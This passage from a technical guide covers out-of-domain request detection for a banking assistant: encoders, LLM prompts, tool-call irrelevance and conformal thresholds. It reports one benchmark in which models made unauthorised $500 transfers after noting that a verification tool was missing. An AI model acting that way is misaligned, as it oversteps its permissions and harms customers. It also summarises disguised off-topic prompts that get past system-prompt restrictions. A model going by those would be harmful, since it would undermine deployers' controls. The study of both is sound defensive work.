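Some recent work also leaves the encoder unadapted on harder tests. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026) uses a frozen encoder with 22 million parameters. It runs k-means within each labelled intent to find two centres, and sets each centre's radius to the average distance of its messages plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those distances. The detector divides a message's distance to each centre by that centre's radius, and flags the message if the smallest result is above 1. With half of BANKING77's intents held out, this reached an F1 of 88.2%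 on the OOD class, against 79.9% for the strongest earlier method in the comparison, which fine-tunes BERT with labels. The full system was worse at naming the supported intents, at 74.9% against 82.5%.

The method uses intent labels to form the clusters and some OOD messages to set the radius. A builder without labels could instead run k-means over all the messages and keep the rest of the procedure. That would amount to Jin and colleagues' first step followed by a tighter boundary, with no training. This is untested, but it would take very little effort to try.

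The main reason to adapt the encoder is to detect near OOD messages. In Xiao and Fan's benchmark, even the best of 33 embeddings averaged only 56% to 72% on the hardest tasks. Their results also show that general-purpose contrastive training can't replace a good match between encoder and domain. Applying the dropout-copy training to language models on general text raised the average AUROC on Reuters news from 65% to 92% for Llama 2, but lowered it from 82% to 78% for Llama 3.

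None of these studies compares how well a strong current embedding model detects near OOD requests with and without label-free clustering and contrastive training. The adaptation would probably still help, because a general encoder isn't trained to emphasize differences like the one between freezing and unfreezing a card. The gain might well be smaller than the twelve points on SearchSnippets, since newer encoders perform better to begin with.

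The bank is a poor candidate for label-free adaptation because it has only 400 messages, less than a twentieth of the smallest training set that Jin and colleagues used, and no OOD messages for choosing K and γ. It would do better to start with a frozen embedding and nearest neighbours, then spend an hour labelling the 400 messages if unsupported card requests still get through. Label-free adaptation suits a builder with thousands of logged messages, which are slow to label, and no settled list of intents to use as labels.

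## Asking a large language model whether a request is supported

A builder who has no example messages, or too few to adapt an encoder, can describe the service to a large language model and have it pick the request that matches each message. This is zero-shot classification with an extra option for messages that match nothing. The names of the four bank actions indicate which differences between messages matter, information that the bank's 400 unlabelled messages lack.

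### A prompt for the bank

The builder writes the instructions once, and the software sends them to the model with each new message:

> Choose the one label that fits the customer's message. Reply with the label only.
>
> - check_balance: see how much money is in an account
> - transfer_money: send money to someone, not cancel or change a transfer
> - freeze_card: block a card temporarily, not cancel or unfreeze it
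> - report_lost_card: tell the bank that a card is lost or stolen
> - none_of_these: anything else, including other banking requests
>
> If more than one action fits, choose the most urgent.

The exclusions after "not" deal with the near OOD requests that the bank can predict. The words "including other banking requests" keep the model from reading the last label as "not about banking". Small changes to this text move the boundary, as these invented outcomes illustrate:

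| Wording | "Why did the shop decline my card?" | "Unfreeze my card" | "Someone has my card, stop it now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four names, "choose the closest" | freeze_card | freeze_card | report_lost_card |
| Four names and none_of_these | none_of_these | freeze_card | report_lost_card |
| The full prompt | none_of_these | none_of_these | report_lost_card |
| The full prompt, plus "if unsure, choose none_of_these" | none_of_these | none_of_these | none_of_these |

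In the last row, the model rejects a message from a customer whose card has been stolen. Her message fits two supported actions, so the correct label is uncertain, but the bank should clearly act. The "if unsure" wording doesn't distinguish doubt about which label fits from doubt about whether the bank should act.

Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt compared two prompts in *Prompting for the Unknown*, using four open models and three intent datasets. One asked for the message's class and told the model to answer "unknown" if unsure. The other asked directly whether the message was an outlier with a different intent. The direct question caught more of the OOD messages, but a larger share of the "if unsure" prompt's flags were correct. Both prompts also contained the five most similar labelled messages, so the effect could differ for a prompt that contains only class names.

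The software must also handle replies that aren't on the list. Rodrigues and Vas (2026) found in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* that on airline requests, where some intents are combinations such as "flight and airfare", the model often returned sensible combinations that the dataset didn't use. A bank can restrict the output to the five labels or treat any other reply as none_of_these.

### What names alone achieve

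Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, using only intent names. They gave it one tool (a function the model can call by name) per intent and left the descriptions empty. They also added a "fallback" tool, told the model to use it for anything out of scope, and required a tool call every time. In each dataset, half the intents were supported and messages from the other half were OOD, so many of the OOD messages were close to supported ones.

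The baseline is a classifier trained on labelled examples of the supported intents, which flagged any message on which its confidence was below 90%. Each cell gives OOD recall, the share of OOD messages caught, with F1 on the OOD class in brackets. The last three datasets come from real applications that the researchers had access to.

| Test set | GPT-4o, names only | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|
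| BANKING77 | 66.0% (71.6%) | 42.5% (61.1%) |
| CLINC150 | 82.9% (84.5%) | 56.0% (70.4%) |
| DSTC Finance | 92.3% (90.4%) | 78.5% (84.2%) |
| In-house banking | 84.9% (77.5%) | 81.7% (79.1%) |
| In-house insurance | 80.7% (80.3%) | 85.6% (79.4%) |
| In-house telecoms | 81.2% (85.4%) | 86.3% (79.1%) |

Given only the intent names, GPT-4o caught about 25 points more of the out-of-domain messages than a classifier with labels on BANKING77 and CLINC150, and about 14 points more on DSTC Finance. On the insurance and telecoms data, the classifier caught more but also rejected more supported messages. Judging by GPT-4o's recall and F1, it rejected about 18% of the supported messages on BANKING77 and 13% on CLINC150, which is a lot for a bank.

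Sali and Toraman suspect that the weak results on BANKING77 come partly from misleading intent names and from messages that fit more than one intent. That would be a milder case of the problem with Haptik's "IMMUNITY" label. Adding a one-sentence definition of each intent is the obvious remedy, though they didn't test it.

GPT-4o also missed more OOD messages when the list of supported intents was longer. It caught 87.4% of them with 37 intents from CLINC150 and 78.7% with 112. On the DSTC Finance data, recall fell from 98.1% with 9 intents to 92.3% with 29. A longer list makes an unsupported request more likely to resemble something on it. The example bank supports only four intents, which should help.

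Trimming a long list of intents for each message does not reliably improve detection. Sali and Toraman tried showing GPT-4o only the five intents whose names were most similar to the message, and OOD recall fell on all six datasets, by up to eight points, possibly because the trimmed list keeps the names most likely to mislead the model. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* reports a gain on one of its two collections, conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot. A classifier trained on ten labelled messages per intent chose which names to keep, and F1 on the OOD class rose from 33% to 45% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Trimming made almost no difference on the other collection, dialogue from television shows.

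### Older, newer and smaller models

Results with ChatGPT in 2024 were much worse. Sali and Toraman cite Wang and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 the BANKING77 intents without examples and got an F1 of 33.8% on the OOD class, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4o. The prompts and splits also differed, so the model doesn't explain the whole gap. In the same 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 lost around 50 points when the list grew from 5 intents to 40. A decision to reject the approach based on those results is worth reconsidering.

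The choice of model mattered even among models available at the same time. In one comparison where the models were given the CLINC150 names, GPT-4o caught 81% of OOD messages, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters caught 56%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 55%.

More recently, Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, all 150 CLINC150 intent names plus an "oos" label, and tested it on 4,500 supported queries and 1,000 of the dataset's own out-of-scope ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 100 labelled examples per intent and 250 out-of-scope ones.

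| | Claude Haiku 4.5, names only | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries caught | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| Supported queries given the right intent | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Supported queries falsely rejected (worked out from recall and F1) | about 3.5% | about 0.2% |

RoBERTa's 58% is almost what Larson and colleagues got in 2019 from BERT with the same number of out-of-scope examples. Haiku caught far more without any such examples, but it also rejected about 160 supported queries, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa, and named the wrong intent more often. Haiku is therefore not always the better choice, but it probably is for a bank that would rather refuse a supported request than make a wrong transfer.

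The list is text, so developers can change it quickly. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150's intents into two hypothetical apps with 75 each and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on the first app and 0% on the second, because it had no output for any of the new labels. Haiku, given the list for each app, scored about 94% on both. This would most benefit a prototype whose intents are still changing.

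Small open models often choose the wrong intent. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters, which averaged 47% accuracy on CLINC150 and 39% on BANKING77 at choosing the right intent from the intents' names. On the requests to Haptik's gaming company, the best model reached 54%. A model that confuses supported intents this often is unlikely to judge reliably whether any of them fits. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow written requests, did better than untuned ones in every matched pair, and one with 3 billion parameters beat several untuned models with 7 billion. SNIPS scores don't help in choosing a small model, because 32 of the 41 scored above 80%, including some that did terribly on other datasets.

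Intent names also don't help much when the intents are vague. On the television dialogue, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had an F1 of 12% on the out-of-scope label. People reached only 63%, so the model's low score was probably due to the categories as well as the model.

### Variants that need labels after all

Sali and Toraman's best results come from methods that use labelled messages, and a builder without labels shouldn't expect to match them. Adding ten labelled examples per intent to the prompt raised GPT-4o's OOD recall on CLINC150 from 82.9% to 87.1%. On BANKING77, the examples lowered OOD recall from 66.0% to 54.9%, even though they made the model much better at naming supported intents. They seem to have led GPT-4o to interpret each banking intent more broadly.

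In the paper's strongest method, a classifier trained on labels proposes an intent, then the language model is given that intent's examples and answers yes or no to whether the message belongs to it. With a neutral prompt for the language model, this caught 62.7% of OOD messages on BANKING77. A more sceptical prompt that stressed subtle differences raised the detection rate to 84.0% but lowered F1 on the supported intents from 93.0% to 89.7%.

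The bank could imitate the two steps without labels. One call would pick an action from the list, and a second would check only whether the message requests that action, using the action's definition instead of examples. The builder could also make the second check strict for transfers and lenient for card freezes. Sali and Toraman didn't try this version.

### When the same model also answers

Many chatbots skip this sorting step and rely on a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation, to keep the model on its subject while it answers. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works.

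They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and one that books medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should handle and what it must refuse, with a standard refusal and some examples. They then put 20 open-weight models, and later some closed ones, into each role. Every assistant received 50 in-domain questions per language, plus 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions on unrelated subjects, first in plain form and then disguised as relevant requests. The English results for some of the models are:

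| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 25% | 2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
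| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% |

The plain questions are very far OOD. An exam question about religion in Europe, for example, has nothing to do with a bank, and a distance score on a frozen encoder would very likely catch it. Llama-3.1 8B still answered three in four of the plain questions. Mistral 24B appears safe on OOD questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of legitimate ones (first column).

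The disguised questions matter more to a bank if people will try to use a general-purpose model at its expense than if customers are just confused about what the assistant does. The two strongest closed models, both from 2025, handled these questions well. However, Lei and colleagues warn that a high score on their test is necessary but not sufficient, and they got a further attack past GPT-5.

Letting a model reason at length before replying had inconsistent effects. With reasoning on, Qwen-3 32B's refusal rate on the plain questions fell from 97% to 38%, while the 30B version's rose from 82% to nearly 100%.

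### Reminding the model of its role

Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's message, coming right before the reply, weakens the effect of the system prompt. After each message, they added a sentence telling the model to go back to its system prompt before responding. Each table cell gives the share of in-domain questions accepted, then the shares of plain and disguised off-topic questions refused.

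| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100%, 70%, 4% | 98%, 98%, 85% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85%, 82%, 24% | 86%, 100%, 97% |
| GPT-5 | 99%, 98%, 63% | 98%, 99%, 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97%, 99%, 37% | 57%, 100%, 94% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74%, 94%, 18% | 37%, 97%, 69% |

For Llama-3.3 and Qwen-3 30B, adding one sentence that reminded the model to return to its system prompt fixed most of the problem with no visible downside. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of in-domain questions. Another reminder, which asked the model to restate the request in its shortest form before responding, had smaller gains and usually smaller losses. It lowered Flash-Lite's in-domain acceptance by 15 points instead of 40. Language also matters. In Hindi, the system-prompt reminder cut Mistral 24B's acceptance of in-domain questions from 67% to 19%.

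The length of the system prompt also has an uneven effect. With only the opening paragraph, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. It refused 85% with six paragraphs and 71% with all eight. A bank that edits its prompt or switches models can't assume that its assistant will still refuse the same requests.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also make a model less likely to refuse. After the human resources assistant had answered one disguised question, Llama-3.3's refusal rate on undisguised questions dropped from nearly 100% to 53%, although Gemma-3's stayed at 99%. This is a reason to sort messages in a separate call that leaves out the assistant's earlier replies, even when the same model then writes the answer. But the sorter can't interpret a message like "yes, do that one" without some context.

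### When the right choice is no tool

A growing number of assistants give a language model descriptions of the available tools instead of using a classifier or a fixed menu. The model calls a tool when the conversation seems to need it. At the bank, "transfer money" would be a tool with two parameters, an amount and a recipient. If a request is unsupported, the model should not call any tool.

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters call a tool that is irrelevant to the request. When the tools were picked at random, the models called them at most 0.16% of the time. When the tools were chosen so that the request happened to fill their parameters, the models called them between 11% and 42% of the time. For example, one request asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the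 only tool checks Nintendo Switch games, given a title and a region. Adding up to four more parameters to the tool, with matching details in the request, raised the rate to 90% for the worst model.

To check that the matching details caused the errors, the researchers replaced one parameter with another that the request didn't mention. Wrong calls fell by 58% for one model and 83% for another.

Their motivating example is a customer who wants a refund when the model has only a tool for transferring funds. The example bank has the same weakness. "Cancel the £600 transfer to my landlord" supplies an amount and a recipient, so it fits the transfer tool even though the customer wants to stop a transfer.

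Telling the model to refuse when no tool is suitable lowered the error rate by about 11 points on average, but had no effect on one of the five models. Adjusting the strength of particular connections inside the network worked much better, cutting Qwen3-8B's error rate from 30% to 4% on the basic test, but it requires access to the model's weights and examples to locate the connections. A bank that rents its model could use a simpler method that the study didn't test, asking for the label first, in a call that contains no parameters, and offering the transfer tool only if the answer is transfer_money. It could also add a "cancel a transfer" tool that only triggers the fallback, so that a cancellation request has a better match than the dangerous transfer tool.

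General discouragement is a poor substitute. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the related question of whether models call tools they don't need. Prompts that described tools as expensive also suppressed calls on hard tasks that couldn't succeed without one, while telling models to call tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. A simple classifier reading the network's internal values could predict whether a tool was needed, with AUROCs of 89% to 96%, but the models' behaviour made little use of that information.

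The best evidence on newer and larger models is *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 263 tasks come in pairs. In one version the model should complete the task, and in the other a single changed detail means it should stop and say so. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

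The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Most of those failures involve problems other than OOD requests, such as contradictory instructions or records that disagree. The category closest to an unsupported request, in which the model lacks a tool it needs, was the easiest of the eight:

| Model | Pairs right when a tool is missing | Pairs right across all categories |
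|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 67% | 45.7% |

Whenever Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 completed a task with the tool available, they stopped when it was missing, so they lost points there by failing tasks they should have finished. This is good news for the bank and a sharp improvement on GPT-4o. But noticing that a tool is missing is easier than noticing that an available tool doesn't quite fit, and nobody has published a test like the PlayStation one for models of this class.

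The models were no more likely to hold back when a mistake would do damage. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information. This matters for banking, where the sensible point for falling back, as calculated earlier, is a 9% chance of OOD for transfers and 91% for card freezes. A model choosing its own tools won't make that distinction unprompted. In the simulated environments, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 even made unauthorised transfers of $500 after writing that the tool for verifying them was missing.

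### Using the model to write training messages

Calling a large model for every message adds delay. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 981 milliseconds per request for Haiku, and 1.8 seconds for the slowest 5%, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa on their own machine. Few banks would have trouble paying the price of about 25 cents per thousand requests. The delay is more of a problem for a voice assistant, for which Rodrigues and Vas put the acceptable limit at half a second.

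The large model can instead do its work in advance, by writing examples that train a small detector. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe in words what counts as off-topic, including awkward cases such as very short messages.
2. Have a large model write system prompts for many imaginary services, each with some on-topic and some off-topic user messages. Vary the subject, length and language.
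3. Train a small classifier that reads a system prompt and a user message together and returns the probability that the message is off-topic.

Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o to write more than two million such pairs. Because the classifier takes a description of the service as input, a bank can in principle use it unchanged by supplying its own description. The classifier handles a message in about 30 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor.

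On 17,201 held-out synthetic pairs, the better of two small classifiers reached an F1 of 99%. GPT-4o mini, asked directly whether each message was off-topic, reached 97%, and a similarity score between the embeddings of the system prompt and the message reached 59%. But the same kind of model wrote both the training and test pairs, so this test favors the trained classifiers. On JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the classifier that did better on the synthetic pairs had an AUROC of 80%, and the other had 92%. The study's examples of off-topic messages, such as a request for a Python program sent to a health-policy assistant, are also mostly far OOD.

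Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested near and far OOD separately in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They had Llama 3 70B write OOD texts and trained a 13-billion-parameter model to classify texts as in-domain and acceptable, in-domain and harmful, or OOD. The in-domain texts were either online comments or chatbot replies. The figures are FPR@95, here the share of OOD texts accepted as in-domain.

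| In-domain text | OOD text | Best detector without OOD training | Trained on synthetic OOD text | Trained on real OOD text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | School mathematics problems | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Statements from ToxiGen, a hate-speech collection | 84% | 13% | 5% |
| Chatbot replies | Replies in two other categories of harm | 90% | 56% | 22% |
| Chatbot replies | Replies in two further categories of harm | 92% | 66% | 51% |

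Synthetic text worked as well as real OOD text for mathematics problems. For neighbouring categories of harm, it helped a lot, but the detector still accepted more than half of the OOD texts. The method uses in-domain class labels but does not require them. A builder could train a detector with two outputs, supported and unsupported, on unlabelled in-domain messages and synthetic OOD ones.

For the bank, the useful synthetic messages are unsupported requests that resemble supported ones, such as requests to unfreeze a card, cancel a transfer, raise a limit or open a joint account. A language model can write several hundred in a few minutes from the definitions in the prompt. Someone then has to read them and remove any requests that the bank does support.

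If every in-domain example comes from customers and every OOD example from a language model, the detector can score well in training by recognising the model's tidy style. It will then accept any unsupported request that a real person types. Chua and colleagues avoided this by generating both in-domain and OOD examples. The bank could likewise add supported requests written by the same model to its 400 real ones, so that style no longer distinguishes the two classes.

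## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

After choosing a score, such as a likelihood, a distance or an entailment probability, a bank must set the threshold at which the assistant falls back. With only in-domain messages, the bank can limit how many supported requests the threshold rejects, but it can't measure how many OOD messages the threshold catches.

### A threshold from in-domain messages alone

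Conformal calibration turns any score into a rule with a known rate of false rejection:

1. Hold out M in-domain messages that played no part in building the detector.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a budget α for false rejections, such as 5%.
4. Calculate (M + 1) × (1 − α), round up, and take the score at that rank as the threshold.
5. Flag a new message if its score is above the threshold.

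With 199 held-out messages and a 5% budget, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. If a new supported request comes from the same source as the held-out messages, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

This argument holds for any score. Even a worthless one would reject 5% of supported requests, and it would catch only about 5% of the OOD ones.

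Rounding matters a little. The simpler procedure described earlier, which held back 200 messages and took the 190th score, rejects a new request that lands in the top 11 of 201, or 5.5%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use the same kind of threshold for a filter that rejects unsupported requests before a large language model answers them. Their guarantee leaves room for the rounding:

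chance of rejecting a supported request ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

Here ε is the budget. With 200 messages and a 5% budget, the limit is just under 5.5%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value for each message:

p(x) = (1 + the number of held-out scores at least as high as the score of x) / (M + 1)

If three of the 199 held-out messages score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 4/200, or 2%. Flagging every message with a p-value of 5% or less gives exactly the threshold above. P-values put all detectors on one scale and let the bank use different budgets for different actions. With M held-out messages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so the detector never flags anything if there are fewer than 19 held-out messages for a 5% budget or fewer than 99 for a 1% budget.

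### How close to 5% the real rate will be

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 messages that the bank might have held out. It has only one set, which may contain unusually many or few odd messages. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the share of supported requests that the detector accepts:

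accepted share ~ Beta(M + 1 − l, l), where l = (M + 1) × α, rounded down

For the bank, this is Beta(190, 10), so the actual false rejection rate lies between about 3% and 8% in nine cases out of ten. With 999 held-out messages, the range narrows to between about 4% and 6%, and the tutorial recommends roughly 1,000 for most purposes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes that a finite test set adds further randomness. If the bank tests its threshold on 100 new supported requests, the detector could reject two or nine of them without anything being wrong.

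Bates and colleagues point out that an average guarantee does not protect a company with an "unlucky" calibration set, and they construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of companies, such as 90%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the Beta distribution is enough. If the bank sets its threshold at the 194th smallest score instead of the 190th, it can be about 94% confident that its true rate of rejecting supported requests is no more than 5%. The detector then rejects only 3% of supported requests on average, but it also catches fewer OOD ones.

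The bank has 400 messages, so holding out 199 leaves 201 for building the detector. A set that small is tolerable for a nearest-neighbour score but too small for most of the other methods.

### When new requests differ from the held-out ones

Conformal calibration assumes that the held-out messages and future in-domain messages are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This assumption fails for messages that staff wrote if customers write differently, and for last year's log after the bank launches a new card.

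*SCOPE* tests what happens when the assumption fails. The in-domain messages were BANKING77 requests covering 38 intents, and the new messages were 500 paraphrases of such requests. A language model wrote the paraphrases to keep the intent, so the assistant should have served all of them. With the threshold set for 5% false rejections, the Mahalanobis distance rejected every paraphrase and a nearest-neighbour score rejected 73%. In a separate test on film reviews, where the new messages did come from the same source, both scores rejected the intended 5%. One model wrote all the paraphrases, and its style may be easier to detect than the variety of real customers, so a bank would probably wrongly reject a smaller share of real requests.

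Some customers may also bear far more of the false rejections than others. For example, a detector with a 5% budget could use all of it on lost-card reports. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* recommends calibrating each group separately. The bank can do this without labels by grouping messages by the action that the assistant proposes. It runs the held-out messages through the component that picks the action, sorts them into four groups and sets a threshold for each. The guarantee then applies to each group separately, whether or not the proposed action is correct. However, each group needs enough messages. If only ten of the 199 messages land in the lost-card group, the smallest possible p-value there is 1/11, or 9%, and the bank would have to collect at least nine more before the detector could reject any message in that group at a 5% budget.

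### OOD messages in the held-out set

A held-out set taken from a log may contain unnoticed OOD messages. If the six highest of the 199 scores belong to OOD messages, the threshold is still the 190th smallest score, but only three of the nine messages above it are in-domain. The detector therefore rejects 1.6% of the 193 in-domain messages instead of the 5% the bank intended. The threshold is too high, so the detector will miss OOD messages that a correct threshold would have caught.

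Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive a limit for the general case. With n₀ in-domain and n₁ OOD messages in the held-out set, and F the average share of those OOD messages that score no higher than the threshold,

chance of rejecting a supported request ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

In the example, F is 0, so the limit is 0.05 − (6/194) × 0.95, or 2.1%. This is slightly above 1.6% because it applies to a new request, which could take any of four places out of 194. If the OOD messages score much like the supported ones, F is about 95%, the term in brackets is about zero and the contamination does no harm. If the OOD messages score lower than the supported ones, the threshold becomes too strict. This can happen with near OOD messages, but Bashari and colleagues think it is uncommon.

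Heavy contamination hurts detection far more. In the logs of Haptik's mattress retailer, 42% of first messages were out of scope. If 80 of the bank's 199 held-out messages were OOD and had the 80 highest scores, the threshold would fall among the OOD scores. The detector would then catch about 12% of new OOD messages, even though its score separates OOD from in-domain messages perfectly.

Deleting the highest-scoring messages to remove contamination before setting the threshold also deletes unusual but legitimate requests, so the threshold ends up too low. Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six image collections with 5% contamination and a 1% limit on false rejections. The uncorrected rule rejected 0.4% of in-domain images, and deleting the top 5% of scores raised this to 3.6%.

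In their own method, a person reads the highest-scoring held-out items and deletes only the confirmed outliers. This kept false rejections at 0.8% and caught 1.8 times as many outliers as the uncorrected rule, compared with 2.0 times for a perfectly clean set. Their guarantee holds only if the person reads at most α × (M + 1) items, which is ten for the bank. Reading those ten would reveal all six OOD messages, and the new threshold would be the 185th smallest of the remaining 193 scores. The bank could read all 199 messages in about half an hour, so the shortcut is more useful to a company with thousands of held-out messages.

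### Why a good AUROC can hide a poor service

The threshold fixes the share of supported requests that the detector rejects, but the people who read or answer flagged messages care about how many of the flags are correct. This share, the precision, depends on how common OOD messages are:

precision = π × c / (π × c + (1 − π) × r)

Here π is the share of traffic that is OOD, c is the share of OOD messages the detector catches, and r is the share of in-domain messages it falsely rejects.

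When OOD messages are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its AUROC is high. On SNIPS, Jin and colleagues' clustering method had an AUROC of 97.6% and an FPR@95 of 8.53%, meaning that it falsely rejected 8.53% of in-domain messages when its threshold was set to catch 95% of OOD ones. Given 10,000 messages, 5% of them OOD, it would catch 475 of the 500 OOD messages and falsely reject 810 of the 9,500 in-domain ones, so only 37% of its flags would be correct. On StackOverflow, where its AUROC was 83.7% and its FPR@95 was 36.82%, it would falsely reject 3,498 messages from the same mix, and 12% of its flags would be correct.

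Experiments rarely show this because their test sets contain a much larger share of OOD messages than most services receive. Jin and colleagues tested on 193 OOD and 506 in-domain messages from SNIPS, and on 235 OOD and 418 in-domain messages from StackOverflow. The next table applies the formula to different shares of OOD messages, with the same detectors and thresholds.

| Share of messages that are OOD | Correct flags, SNIPS | Correct flags, StackOverflow |
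|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 37% | 12% |
| 25% | 79% | 46% |
| As in the test set (28% and 36%) | 81% | 59% |

The formula holds up in practice. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests one detector on three pools of data. In two of them, most or all of the items were of the kind the detector looks for, and its precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% were, and its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. Someone who had validated the detector on the first two pools and assumed the same precision on the third would have overestimated it about fivefold.

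The ranking of detectors can also change when the inputs they are meant to catch are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. It finds that when 1% of images are generated, a single model has a precision of 57% and a combination of several models has a precision of only 13%, because the combination raises 9.4 times as many false alarms.

If 5% of a bank's messages are OOD, even a detector that catches all of them would produce 500 correct flags and 475 false ones per 10,000 messages if it also rejected 5% of in-domain messages. The bank would have to keep the false rejection rate below about 0.6% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

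Some researchers, including Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), recommend the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) instead of the AUROC when one class is rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the usual justification that AUPRC concentrates on the rare class, and explains that it gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring items, whichever class is rare. That may suit a team that reads only the most suspicious messages. But AUPRC changes with the share of OOD messages in the test set, so a published value doesn't carry over to the bank. It is simpler to ask for the two error rates at a stated threshold and put one's own π into the formula.

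### Choosing a budget for each action

The earlier cost calculation gave the level of doubt at which the assistant should fall back for each action. Most detectors don't give a reliable probability, so the bank has to compare thresholds by their total cost. With W the cost of acting wrongly on an OOD message and F the cost of a needless fallback, the average cost per message is

π × W × (1 − c) + (1 − π) × F × r

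Suppose 1,000 messages are headed for each action and 5% of them are OOD. As before, W and F are 10 and 1 for transfers, and 2 and 20 for freezes. These figures and the share of OOD messages caught at each budget are invented.

| False rejection budget | OOD messages caught | Total cost, transfers | Total cost, card freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 500 | 100 |
| 1% | 40% | 310 | 250 |
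| 5% | 70% | 198 | 980 |
| 20% | 90% | 240 | 3,810 |

For transfers, the 5% budget is the best of the four options. For card freezes, having no detector is best, because each needless fallback could leave a thief with a working card. A detector with the 1% budget would be better than none for card freezes only if more than a fifth of the messages routed to that action were OOD. That is possible, since questions about declined cards and requests to unfreeze a card would also be routed there.

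The bank needs to know π and c to set budgets this way, and it can't estimate either from in-domain messages. Until it has estimates, it can still base the budgets on which error is worse in each case, with a generous budget for transfers and a very small one for freezes.

Where staff read flagged messages in batches, the bank may prefer to limit the share of false flags directly, to a chosen level q. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, keeps this share at or below q on average. The bank sorts the N p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most i × q / N, and flags every message up to that position. This needs a large held-out set. For a week's 1,000 messages and q = 20%, the procedure flags either no messages or at least 25 if the held-out set has 199 messages. With 999 held-out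 messages, it can flag as few as five.

### What SCOPE found on a frozen model

*SCOPE* compares several detectors on the internal values of one frozen 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The researchers' own detector is a linear readout, a simple classifier that maps the model's internal values at one layer to a number between 0 and 1. They calibrate its threshold on in-domain messages, then use a sequential test to confirm that it keeps rejecting more than the budget allows. The table gives AUROC, with FPR@95 in brackets.

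| In-domain messages | Mahalanobis distance | Trained readout |
|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 99.9% (0.5%) | 100% (0%) |
| CLINC150, travel requests | 86.1% (74.5%) | 100% (0%) |
| CLINC150, banking requests | 79.9% (96.3%) | 100% (0%) |
| BANKING77, some of the intents | 67.1% (82.6%) | 95.8% (18.2%) |

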